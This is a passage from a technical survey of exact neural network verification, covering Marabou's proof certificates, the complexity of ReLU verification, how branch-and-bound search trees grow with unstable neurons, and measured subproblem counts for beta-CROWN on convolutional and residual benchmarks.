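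Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou, a verifier based on the simplex method. Their proof tree copies the search tree and stores a certificate at each leaf. They illustrate it with a network that has inputs x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1] and two ReLUs in sequence, with z1 = x1 − x2, z2 = −2·h1 and output h2. The verifier has to show that the output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the finished tree has three leaves:

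- If neuron 1 is inactive, z1 ≤ 0, but z1 = x1 − x2 is at least 1.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 inactive, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, z2 ≥ 0, but z2 = −2(x1 − x2) is at most −2.

The certificate for the last leaf assigns the weights −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0 to the subproblem's five equations. The weights can be negative because they multiply equations, not inequalities. The weighted sum of the equations is −2·x1 + 2·x2 − z2 = 0, but the left side is at most −2 within the variables' bounds.

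Checking such a tree is much simpler than finding it. The checker confirms that the root matches the original problem. It also confirms that the two children of every split are the two phases of a ReLU in the network, so no case is missing. At each leaf, it computes the combination of equations and confirms the contradiction. It never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

A verifier often closes a leaf while some neurons are still undecided. The proof must then also justify the bounds the verifier used there. A single run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, so Isac and colleagues avoid recording every step by keeping two vectors for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its upper bound. Each vector is enough to derive its bound directly from the original bounds and the splits. Linear equations cannot justify tightenings that use the ReLU itself, such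 as inferring z ≤ 5 from h ≤ 5. The proof stores these as lemmas, which the checker compares with a fixed list of rules. *PICID* (2025) explains that such a lemma applies to the whole subtree below the node where the verifier learned it.

With this approach, users need to trust the checker rather than the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that verifiers are complex programs optimised for speed, and that proving them correct is usually intractable. A checker is small enough to prove correct, and according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), researchers have produced a certified one for Marabou's proofs.

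The certificate at each leaf is small, but the tree can be exponentially large. Isac and colleagues point out that a method that gave a short proof of every true property would show that NP equals coNP, which is an open question and most likely false.

### Rounding errors and time limits

Rounding cannot make the search infinite, because counting splits involves no rounded arithmetic, but it can make the verdict at a leaf wrong. If the lower bound is slightly too high, the verifier may discard a subproblem that contains a counterexample. A bound that is slightly too low makes the verifier split more than necessary or leaves a leaf undecided when no splits remain.

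To measure how often the certificates fail, Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on four properties of each of 45 collision avoidance networks, the same family Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex. Marabou reported that no counterexample exists for 113 of the 180 queries, and its proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected the certificates of 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. These leaves came from 16 queries, and a significant number came from a single query.

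They then passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose logical solver whose arithmetic is more reliable than a typical network verifier's. It took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that none contained a counterexample, so Marabou's verdicts were right even though its certificates for these leaves were wrong. This suggests using a fast verifier for most of the proof and a slower, more precise solver for the leaves that fail the check.

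Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the original verification. But the proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof production starts, so checking them would not catch an error there. Isac and colleagues also switched off several bound-tightening components that their method did not yet support. They tested a simplex-based verifier on one family of small networks, so the failure rate may differ for large networks or for bound propagation on GPUs.

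Time is the more common obstacle. With 100 unstable neurons, the limit of 2ᵁ leaves is about 10³⁰, although realistic trees are far smaller. Wang and colleagues note that in most real cases their verifier either finishes or times out before it has split every unstable neuron. Their algorithm also stops when the number of open subproblems reaches a memory limit. Even when an interrupted run returns "unknown", the smallest lower bound among the open subproblems is still a valid lower bound for the whole problem.

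In tests on seven networks, each β-CROWN run was limited to three minutes, and some images stayed undecided. On one network for handwritten digits, β-CROWN proved robustness for 70.5% of the 200 images, while 76.5% withstood an attack. That left 6% with neither a proof nor a counterexample. On a larger convolutional CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN proved robustness for 46.5% and 65% withstood the attack, which left 18.5% undecided.

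## How the search tree grows with the number of unstable neurons

With U unstable neurons, phase splitting produces at most 2ᵁ leaves, one for each phase pattern, which assigns a phase to every unstable neuron. This count differs from the number of patterns that some input realises, and both differ from the number of subproblems a verifier visits.

### Phase patterns and the inputs that realise them

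The running example has three unstable neurons and therefore eight phase patterns. Only four of these patterns occur in the input box, because neuron 3 is never active and the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 cut the box into four pieces. The trees compared earlier had between 3 and 11 nodes, and therefore between two and six leaves, so a tree can have fewer or more leaves than the number of patterns that occur.

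In a network with one hidden layer, geometry limits the realised patterns. The boundary z = 0 of each neuron is a hyperplane in the input space (a line if there are two inputs), and all inputs in the same piece between the hyperplanes have the same phases. *Using activation histograms to bound the number of affine regions* (2021) states that the number of patterns equals the number of pieces. According to a 1975 theorem of Zaslavsky, which *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses, U hyperplanes cut a space of d dimensions into at most

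C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

pieces, where C(U, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the U hyperplanes. The maximum occurs when the hyperplanes are in general position, so that a small shift of any of them leaves the number of pieces unchanged.

The case of two inputs is easy to check. The k-th line crosses the earlier lines in at most k − 1 points, which divide it into at most k parts, and each part cuts one existing piece in two. With 20 lines the total is at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211. The limit rises quickly with the number of inputs:

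| Inputs d | Realised patterns at most, for 20 neurons in one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

When d ≥ U, the sum equals 2ᵁ and the formula excludes no patterns. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so this limit seldom helps for image classifiers.

Deeper networks can have many more pieces, because the boundary of a neuron in a later layer bends wherever an earlier neuron changes phase. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most w neurons each, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to w^(L·d) (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*). The collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 10⁵¹ pieces,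 compared with about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Typical numbers may be much lower. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves depth-independent upper limits on the average number of pieces in randomly initialised networks, but these limits do not cover the worst case.

A program can also count the realised patterns directly. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) do this by starting in one piece, finding the neurons that form its boundary, and switching the phase of one of them to move into a neighbouring piece. They use the number of pieces as an indicator of how hard it is to optimise over a network.

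### Why the tree follows neither count

A tree can be smaller than the number of realised patterns because a verifier may close a subproblem long before it has fixed every phase. At a leaf with k undecided neurons, a single bound settles 2ᵏ patterns. In the three-node tree of the running example, the leaf where neuron 3 is inactive covers all four realised patterns.

A tree can also be larger, because a verifier fixes one phase at a time, even if no input has the resulting combination. In a network with one hidden layer, a linear program detects an empty subproblem as soon as it appears, since the split constraints are exact linear conditions on the input. Suppose such a network has two input variables, and a verifier splits 20 neurons in a fixed order, discards every empty subproblem immediately, and never closes a subproblem through its bound. After k splits, at most 1 + k(k + 1)/2 subproblems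 still contain inputs. Over all levels, at most 1,561 subproblems contain inputs and at most 1,140 are empty, so the tree has at most 2,701 nodes, compared with more than two million in the full binary tree.

When the verifier splits a deeper neuron, it may not detect that a resulting subproblem contains no input. In the running example, the verifier splits neuron 3 first. No input makes neuron 3 active, but the relaxed problem for the active case still has feasible points, so the verifier splits twice more before it can close that side. As a result, five of the tree's seven nodes contain no input.

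The limit of 2ᵁ is therefore a worst case, reached only if no bound closes a subproblem early. *Learning to Split* uses this limit to score splits when it trains a program to choose them. If k neurons are undecided at a node, the subtree below has at most 2ᵏ − 1 internal nodes. After the verifier finishes the subtree, the program's penalty is the number of internal nodes visited divided by that maximum. The penalty is near 0 when the split led to early pruning and near 1 when the verifier had to search almost the whole subtree.

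Some early methods came close to the maximum. Katz and colleagues explain that when each ReLU is encoded as a plain either-or condition, a general-purpose logical solver may have to enumerate all the cases. They and others observed this growth in practice, and it limited the encoding to very small networks.

### What NP-completeness says about the tree

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verification is hard by translating 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false". The question is whether some assignment satisfies at least one condition in every clause. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and computes for each clause

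1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

where each q is either an input or 1 minus an input. If all inputs are exactly 0 or 1, this value is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it does not. The sum over all clauses then equals the number of clauses only if the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

The difficulty is to keep the inputs near 0 or 1. For this purpose Katz and colleagues had the network compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each input x and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that for ε up to 1/2 every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. An input of 0.5 for every variable then passes the test and satisfies every clause, since three halves add up to more than 1, even if the formula has no solution. Their replacement is

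max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

The other half of the theorem says that the problem belongs to NP, meaning that whenever a counterexample exists, a program can confirm this quickly from a short piece of evidence. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as evidence but did not show that some violating input can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange used the phases instead. Given a phase for every ReLU, one linear program decides whether an input with those phases violates the property, just as at a leaf with no undecided neurons. This argument also provides the missing limit on the input's written length. An extended version of the Katz paper repaired the translation from 3-SAT in a slightly different way but did not fill this gap, though the theorem itself was never in serious doubt.

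If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, because a verifier can solve one linear program for each phase pattern. A large number of inputs and weights therefore does not make the problem hard on its own.

Because verification is NP-complete, unless P equals NP, every verifier that spends polynomial time on each subproblem must build trees larger than any polynomial for some problems. NP-completeness does not determine which problems these are or how large the tree will be for a given network. The running example belongs to the same NP-complete class, but a tree of three nodes solves it. Katz and colleagues similarly expected poor performance in the worst case but found that Reluplex could ignore many ReLUs during its search.

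Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and that it remains NP-hard when every weight and constant is either zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extended the result for one hidden layer and one output to any upper limit on the output and any input region that contains an open set.

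Having few inputs helps only up to a point. A verifier can enumerate all the linear pieces of a network in time of about w^(L·d), where d is the number of inputs, multiplied by a polynomial. Froese and colleagues proved that this is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed assumption that 3-SAT requires exponential time. For networks of constant depth, the exponent has to grow in proportion to d. If the depth can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input. These theorems also imply that a verifier that spends polynomial time per subproblem cannot always keep its trees much smaller than the running time the theorems require, because its total running time would then fall below that bound.

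In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) studies a model in which an adversary chooses a network and random noise then changes every weight and constant independently. He proves that no verifier can run in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. This suggests that verification can be hard even without exact coincidences among a network's weights, which training would be unlikely to produce.

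The proof translates a formula with q clauses into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network's largest output is exactly (q − r)/3, where r is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Distinguishing formulas with r = 0 from formulas with r at least q/10 is NP-hard. The verifier's threshold is halfway between the largest outputs for r = 0 and r = q/10, so it is q/60 from each. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to q, but at a noise level of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) it is very likely to stay below q/60, and the chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−q/8).

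Soltanalian's theorem, published as a technical report, rules out one explanation of hardness, but he does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The theorem also does not determine how many splits a given method needs on a given network.

### A family that needs 3ⁿ leaves

For the triangle relaxation, we can answer that question with a specific family of networks, without assuming anything about whether P equals NP. The family below extends the running example as an illustration and is not a published result.

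Take n independent copies of the first layer of the running example. Each copy has its own inputs x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and its own neurons with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The output is

f = 2n + m − (the sum of h1 + h2 over all copies), with 0 < m < 1.

The true maximum of h1 + h2 is 2 in every copy, so the minimum of f is m and the property f ≥ 0 holds. The relaxed maximum is 3 per copy, so the lower bound on f before any split is m − n.

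The copies share no inputs, and every split constraint involves only one copy. The linear program therefore maximises h1 + h2 in each copy separately and adds the results. The table lists the possible states of a copy, where + means a split made the neuron active and − means a split made it inactive. The proof below uses the last column.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Relaxed maximum of h1 + h2 | Probability |
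|---|---|---|---|
| not split | not split | 3 | 1 |
| + | not split | 3 | 2/3 |
| not split | + | 3 | 2/3 |
| − | not split | 2 | 1/3 |
| not split | − | 2 | 1/3 |
| + | − | 2 | 1/3 |
| − | + | 2 | 1/3 |
| + | + | 2 | 1/3 |
| − | − | 0 | 0 |

A copy is open while its relaxed maximum is 3 and closed once the maximum is at most 2.

A tree with 3ⁿ leaves is easy to find. The verifier splits neuron 1 of the first copy, which closes the copy in the inactive child, and then splits neuron 2 in the active child. This gives three leaves, each with the first copy closed. Below each leaf, the verifier repeats these splits for each remaining copy in turn. At the end every copy has a relaxed maximum of 2, so the bound is m and every leaf is finished.

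To show that no other order of splits does better, we pick one of the sign patterns (−, +), (+, −) and (+, +) independently for each copy, with probability 1/3 each. We then start at the root of any finished tree and, at every split, follow the child that matches the chosen sign. This leads to exactly one leaf, so the leaf probabilities add up to 1. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the entries in the last column of the table for the states of its copies.

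Consider a leaf with a probability above zero. None of its copies has both neurons inactive, so every copy has a relaxed maximum of 2 or 3. If even one copy were open, the bound would be at most

2n + m − 2(n − 1) − 3 = m − 1,

which is negative. The verifier could not discard the leaf as empty either, because some input realises each of the three sign patterns. So every copy must be closed, each contributes a factor of 1/3, and the leaf has probability 3⁻ⁿ. Since the probabilities add up to 1, there must be 3ⁿ such leaves.

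When both neurons in a copy are inactive, the copy's maximum is 0, which leaves enough slack to offset two open copies. A leaf with a copy in this state can therefore finish early. The random choice never selects this state, so those leaves do not count toward the 3ⁿ.

With n = 10 there are 20 unstable neurons, and the smallest tree has 59,049 leaves and 118,097 nodes. All four sign patterns of a copy occur for some input, and so do all 1,048,576 patterns of the network. The smallest tree has about 6% as many leaves as there are patterns, but its size still grows by a factor of about 1.73 for each additional unstable neuron.

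Recomputing the intermediate bounds after each split does not help, because z2 can still take any value from −2 to 2 when z1 ≥ 0, and a split in one copy does not restrict the others. Ehlers also tightens bounds by assuming that a counterexample exists, which here means that the outputs h1 + h2, summed over all copies, exceed 2n + m. While four or more copies are open, they can reach this total without any one copy having to take a particular value, so the assumption does not narrow any neuron's range. Even with both kinds of tightening, the tree needs at least 3^(n−3) leaves.

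The margin m matters as much as the number of neurons. Each open copy lowers the bound by 1, so a larger margin lets the verifier leave some copies open. If m is at least 1, the same argument shows that the smallest tree has 3^(n−k) leaves, where k is m rounded down, as long as k is at most n. For ten copies this gives:

| Margin m | Smallest number of leaves |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59,049 |
| 2.5 | 6,561 |
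| 5 | 243 |
| 10 | 1 |

All four problems use the same network except for one constant, and they have the same 20 unstable neurons. Even if the margin grows with the network as n/2, the smallest tree still has about 3^(n/2) leaves.

### Does any network reach the limit of 2ᵁ?

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues consider activation functions with up to K linear pieces, where K is 2 for ReLUs. They show that U unstable neurons have at most Kᵁ patterns and conclude that an exact verifier faces Ω(Kᵁ) subproblems in the worst case. This doesn't follow, because Ω denotes a lower bound, up to a constant factor, and the number of possible patterns gives only an upper bound. Justifying Ω(2ᵁ) for ReLUs requires showing that some problems force a verifier to visit that many subproblems. The family above is not enough because it forces only 3^(U/2).

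A small change to the family is enough. Remove the ReLU from neuron 2 in every copy, so that each copy contributes h1 + z2 instead of h1 + h2. The network can carry z2 to the output through a neuron that is always active. Each copy now has one unstable neuron, and U = n. The upper edge of its triangle gives

h1 + z2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + x1 − x2,

whose maximum is 3, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. In the inactive child, h1 + z2 = x1 − x2, which is at most 2. In the active child it equals 2·x1, which is also at most 2.

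With f = 2n + m − (the sum of h1 + z2) and m between 0 and 1, a leaf with an unsplit neuron has a bound of at most m − 1, which is negative. Every leaf must therefore fix all n neurons, so the tree has exactly 2ⁿ leaves. Zhou and colleagues' claim thus holds for phase splitting on the triangle relaxation, although their appendix does not prove it.

This exponential growth does not extend to every exact method. A verifier that detects that the copies are independent could maximize each one separately, with 2n leaves in total here and 3n in the earlier family. The trees grow exponentially because a single path must correct the error in all the copies. Adding one linear inequality per copy to link its two neurons also removes the 3ⁿ growth.

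### What stabilising neurons saves

If k unstable neurons become stable before the search starts, for instance through tighter bounds, the limit falls from 2ᵁ to 2^(U−k). Stabilising 10 of 100 neurons divides it by 1,024, from about 10³⁰ to about 10²⁷, which is still too large for an exhaustive search. Training can also produce networks with more stable neurons. Plate and colleagues describe a trade-off between the redundancy that makes a network model attractive and the computation needed to optimise over it.

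When one neuron becomes stable, the limit halves, but the actual tree can shrink by more or less than that. In the 3ⁿ family, if the specification guarantees z1 ≥ 0 in one copy, that copy needs only one split and has two leaves instead of three, so the smallest tree shrinks by a factor of 1.5. If the specification guarantees z1 ≤ 0 instead, the copy is closed without any split and the tree shrinks by a factor of 3.

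Stabilising a neuron during the search reduces the maximum number of leaves only below the child where it happens. Suppose 20 neurons are undecided, and splitting on one of them stabilises ten others in one child and none in the other. The subtree then has at most 2⁹ + 2¹⁹ = 524,800 leaves, about half of the 1,048,576 possible if the split stabilised no other neuron.

Stabilising more neurons in the same child would barely lower the limit, because the other child alone can have up to 2¹⁹ (524,288) leaves. Stabilising five neurons in each child instead would lower the limit to 32,768.

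The same effect accumulates when every split stabilises other neurons. The table gives the resulting limits for 20 unstable neurons:

| Other neurons stabilised by each split | Leaves at most | Growth per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 | 2 |
| One, in one child only | 17,711 | 1.62 |
| One in each child | 1,024 | 1.41 |

In the middle row, one child has U − 1 undecided neurons and the other has U − 2, so the limit for U neurons is the sum of the limits for U − 1 and U − 2. The limit therefore grows like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.62 per neuron. In the bottom row, both children have U − 2 undecided neurons, so the limit doubles only once for every two neurons. Growth is still exponential in all three cases, but a verifier that stabilises even one additional neuron per split can handle a much larger U with the same number of subproblems.

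## Tree growth measured on convolutional and residual networks

Verifiers regularly prove properties of networks with hundreds of unstable neurons, even though the upper bound of 2ᵁ leaves is then enormous. Published experiments measure how many subproblems these proofs took. The counts depend on the architecture, the size of the input region, how the network was trained, and often the verifier's time limit.

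### Depth and the size of the input region

The running example shows how the region affects instability. Instead of the full box, take a small one around the input (0.5, 0.2) in which each coordinate can move by up to r. The pre-activations at the centre are z1 = 0.7 and z2 = 0.3, and each can move by 2r. The table uses interval arithmetic for neuron 3:

| r | Range of z1 | Range of z2 | Upper bound of z3 | Unstable neurons | Leaves at most |
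|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.50 | −1.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 to 1.10 | −0.10 to 0.70 | −0.70 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.36 | −0.02 to 1.42 | −0.42 to 1.02 | −0.06 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.40 | −0.10 to 1.50 | −0.50 to 1.10 | 0.10 | 3 | 8 |

A neuron becomes unstable once the region reaches the neuron's boundary z = 0, so a larger perturbation can only add unstable neurons. In the last row, linear bound propagation would lower the upper bound of z3 to −0.45 and keep neuron 3 stable.

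The computed ranges widen with depth even when the true ranges grow slowly. Suppose every layer turns two values a and b into a + b and a − b, and adds constants large enough to keep all neurons active. Two such layers return 2a and 2b plus constants, so the true ranges double every two layers. Interval arithmetic doubles its ranges at every layer because it treats a + b and a − b as independent. After ten layers, its ranges are 32 times as wide as the true ones.

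Linear propagation avoids this error because active neurons are exactly linear. At an unstable neuron, it must use a relaxation, whose error widens the ranges of later layers and makes more of their neurons unstable.

Bunel and colleagues measured how much rebuilding intermediate bounds helps as a region shrinks. They centred an input box on a network's minimum and reduced it step by step. At each step they computed the lower bound twice, once after rebuilding all intermediate bounds and once after changing only the limits on the input. Rebuilding gave higher bounds, and the advantage was larger on a deep collision avoidance network than on a shallow one.

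### Convolutions keep early splits local

A convolutional layer arranges its neurons in several grids, called channels, and each neuron reads only a small patch of the layer before. The three CIFAR-10 networks that Wang and colleagues used for their main comparison, called Base, Wide and Deep, begin with two or four such layers and end with fully connected ones. Their published layer lists imply these numbers of ReLUs for images of 32 by 32 pixels:

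| Network | ReLUs in each hidden layer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,048, then 1,024, then 100 | 3,172 |
| Wide | 4,096, then 2,048, then 100 | 6,244 |
| Deep | 2,048 three times, then 512, then 100 | 6,756 |

(The list gives 412 inputs for Deep's first fully connected layer, but 8 channels of 8 by 8 neurons make 512, so 412 is probably a misprint.)

A first-layer neuron in these networks takes input from a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in three colours, which is 48 of the 3,072 input values. A split constraint on it therefore does not directly restrict the other 98% of the input. The neuron feeds at most 2 by 2 positions in each channel of the next layer, which is 64 of 1,024 neurons in Base and 128 of 2,048 in Wide.

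The patch grows more slowly in Deep, where the second and third layers use 3 by 3 patches. A first-layer neuron can influence at most 72 of the 2,048 neurons in the second layer, 200 of the 2,048 in the third and 128 of the 512 in the fourth. It can influence every neuron only in the fully connected layer.

An early split tightens few of the neurons in the next layers. First-layer neurons with separate patches resemble the independent copies in the 3ⁿ family, where splitting in one copy had no effect on the others. The resemblance is incomplete because the fully connected layers combine all the patches, and a split in those layers can strongly affect the output bound.

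Bunel and colleagues found that splitting on the sparsest convolutional layer, the one whose weight matrix has the most zeros, often did little to improve the overall bound. Their rule BaBSR therefore considers the undecided neurons of a large convolutional layer with small patches only when the estimated gains everywhere else are small. In that case, Bunel and colleagues regard the estimates as unreliable and suggest choosing at random, with a preference for the denser layers.

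### What a skip connection adds

A residual network contains skip connections, which carry a layer's values past one or more later layers and add them to the result. A simple block takes the values h and computes

y = h + V·max(0, W·h + b),

where W and V are weight matrices and b holds constants. Suppose the backward pass of bound propagation has reached y with the bound f ≥ A·y + c. The term A·h continues directly to h along the skip connection. The other term goes through the ReLUs as usual, so the coefficients of h become

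A′ = A + (A·V·D + βᵀ·S)·W,

with the slopes D, multipliers β and signs S of β-CROWN. The verifier simply adds the coefficients from the two paths.

The two paths added in a residual block depend on the same input, so their values can partly cancel, which interval arithmetic ignores. For example, if x is in [−1, 1] and a block computes y = x − max(0, x), the true range of y is [−1, 0]. Interval arithmetic adds the ranges of the two paths and gets [−2, 1], so a ReLU applied to y would look unstable.

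Linear propagation with the lower line h ≥ x gives y ≤ x − x = 0. With the upper line h ≤ (x + 1)/2, it gives y ≥ (x − 1)/2 ≥ −1. Both bounds are exact, and the ReLU is stable.

Skip connections also carry relaxation errors further. In a plain network, an unstable neuron's error stops if every neuron that receives its output is inactive. In a residual block, the skip connection still passes the error on at full size, and the path through the block may add to it or cancel part of it, depending on the signs of the weights.

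### Branch counts for Base, Wide and Deep

Zhou and colleagues' example network has 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons and the same layer sizes as Wide, so 13% to 26% of its ReLUs are unstable. Splitting even 800 neurons can produce up to 2⁸⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10²⁴¹.

Measured trees are nowhere near this. In Wang and colleagues' 2021 comparison, each verifier had up to an hour for each of 100 properties per network. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN themselves and took the linear programming figures from that method's developers. The table gives mean branches and, in brackets, the share of properties that timed out:

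| Network | Linear programming, BaBSR | β-CROWN, BaBSR | β-CROWN, filtered smart branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,021 (36%) | 509,609 (6%) | 208,018 (3%) |
| Wide | 813 (49%) | 217,691 (3%) | 116,913 (2%) |
| Deep | 401 (39%) | 205 (0%) | 41 (0%) |

A balanced binary tree with 116,913 nodes is about 16 levels deep. Real trees are uneven, so some paths are longer, but a typical proof on Wide fixes only a small fraction of the hundreds of undecided phases before the bound reaches zero.

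Choosing better neurons to split cut the average tree size by more than half on Base and by a factor of five on Deep. Mean time on Deep fell only from 6.12 to 5.69 seconds, probably because the verifier spends most of that time on the initial bounds and the first few batches, which it needs for any tree.

The larger networks have smaller trees. Deep has more than twice as many ReLUs as Base, but its trees are thousands of times smaller on average.

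The 100 properties for each network have their own perturbation radii and competing classes, so the comparison is between three sets of problems rather than three architectures under equal conditions. The margins may also differ, and in the 3ⁿ family the margin strongly affected tree size.

### Unfinished runs

A verifier that runs out of time has examined only part of its tree. The linear programming method took about 2.3 seconds per branch on Base, so it could examine around 1,550 branches in an hour. Its mean of 1,021 branches is low because the solver is slow, and is not evidence that its trees are 200 times smaller than those of β-CROWN.

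Unfinished runs can also dominate an average by raising it. Wang and colleagues do not say how the means treat timeouts, but each timeout most likely counts as a full hour. If so, with filtered smart branching, the three unfinished Base properties would account for 10,800 of the 11,823 seconds spent on all 100 properties, and the other 97 would average 10.5 seconds. This fits their statement that β-CROWN solves over 90% of the properties within 10 seconds.

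If branches accumulate at a steady rate, those three properties also account for about 90% of the branches. The remaining 97 would average roughly 19,000 branches, compared with 208,018 overall, and the three unfinished trees would have more than six million each. On Wide, two properties account for 92% of the time by the same calculation. These means mostly reflect the time limit and the number of timeouts, so a median would describe the usual case better.

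Counterexamples also distort the counts, because the search ends at the first subproblem that reveals one, so the size of the tree depends on the order in which the verifier visits subproblems. That order doesn't matter when the verifier proves a property, since it must close every leaf.

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, first visit the subproblems that look most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by each subproblem's depth in the tree and how far its bound falls below zero. They report speed-ups of up to 25 times on handwritten digits and up to 80 times on CIFAR-10, in tests on 690 problems from five networks. The gains were concentrated on false properties, so an average that mixes proved and refuted properties depends partly on the search order.

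### Large networks with few undecided images

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues covers a wider range of network sizes. It uses 1,000 images per network to compare the share that CROWN proves robust without splits, the share that β-CROWN proves robust with splits, and the share that withstands an attack, which is an upper limit on what any verifier can prove. The ReLU counts for the convolutional networks are calculated from the layer lists, with strides inferred from the sizes of the fully connected layers.

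| Network | ReLUs | CROWN | β-CROWN | Attack limit | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 16.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% | 14.3% |
| Digits, 8 layers of 100 | 800 | 18.2% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| Digits, 5 layers of 200 | 1,000 | 29.2% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 12.7% |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 25.9% | 73.5% | 91.1% | 17.6% |
| Digits, small convolutional | 3,604 | 15.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 0.5% |
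| Digits, large convolutional | 48,064 | 71.1% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 35.9% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 42.1% | 51.6% | 55.0% | 3.4% |

On the fully connected network with 1,600 ReLUs, 17.6% of the images remain undecided, compared with 1.1% on the convolutional network, which has 30 times as many ReLUs. Among the fully connected networks, moving from five layers to eight raises the undecided share at both widths. This is consistent with the effect of depth on the bounds, although differences in the networks' weights may also contribute.

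The same experiment included a residual network for CIFAR-10. CROWN proved 24.1% of the images in about a second each, and β-CROWN proved 24.8%, which equals the upper bound set by the attack. Splitting was necessary for only about seven of the 1,000 images. The result reflects this network more than skip connections, since three quarters of the images were either misclassified or open to attack.

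Small networks can be hard to verify when the input regions are large. The collision avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and their properties cover whole ranges of flight situations instead of small changes to one image. In tests by Bunel and colleagues, Reluplex decided 79% of 188 such properties within two hours.

More recently, in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN examined about 7.2 million subproblems on this benchmark, roughly 52,000 for each of the 138 properties it verified. Those subproblems come from splitting the input box, so the count does not measure phase splitting, but it does show that a network with 300 ReLUs can take more work to verify than one with several thousand.

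### Residual benchmarks since 2021

The annual competition has since added larger residual networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, data sets with more classes than CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues reported results on them in 2025, both for clipping alone and for clipping with BICCOS, a method that derives extra constraints from branches the verifier has already finished. The ceiling in the table is the number of instances that could still be true:

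| Benchmark | Ceiling | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping with BICCOS | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar10-resnet | 72 | 60 | 63 | 64 | 8 |
| cifar100 | 168 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 37 |
| tinyimagenet | 157 | 135 | 138 | 144 | 13 |

The best combination proves 89%, 78% and 92% of the instances under the ceiling. Most of the progress on cifar10-resnet came earlier, with the move to fast bound propagation. ERAN verified 43 of the 72 instances in the 2021 competition, and VeriNet verified 48 in 2022. On the two larger benchmarks, the verifier PyRAT proved 68 and 49 instances in 2024, and Marabou proved none. Zhou and colleagues ran the four methods based on β-CROWN on the same hardware, but the older results come from the competition's own machines, so comparisons with them are not controlled.

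The larger networks again have smaller average trees. With plain β-CROWN, verified instances average 2,106 subproblems on cifar10-resnet and 831 on tinyimagenet, where each subproblem takes about 10 milliseconds, more than twice as long as on cifar10-resnet.

With a limit of 100 seconds, a verifier at that speed can finish trees of at most about 10,000 subproblems. Instances that need more count as undecided and are left out of the average. The average of 831 therefore covers only the instances solved within the time limit, and the 13 to 22 undecided instances may need trees of any size above about 10,000 subproblems.

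Memory sets a similar limit. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, Wang and colleagues processed up to 4,096 subproblems at a time for small convolutional networks, but only 10 for the large one and 8 for the residual network. With batches that small, a verifier loses much of the parallelism that made large trees practical.

α,β-CROWN, which includes the clipping method, won the competition in 2025 and again in 2026. The competition score adds up many kinds of benchmark, so these wins do not show how much the counts on residual networks have improved since.

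### Training networks that are easier to verify

Networks with identical layers can need trees of very different sizes. Zhou and colleagues tested three pairs of CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255. The two networks in each pair share an architecture but differ in their training. The A networks have the same layer sizes as Wide, and the B networks have 16,634 ReLUs. Times are averages over the verified images, out of 200 per network.

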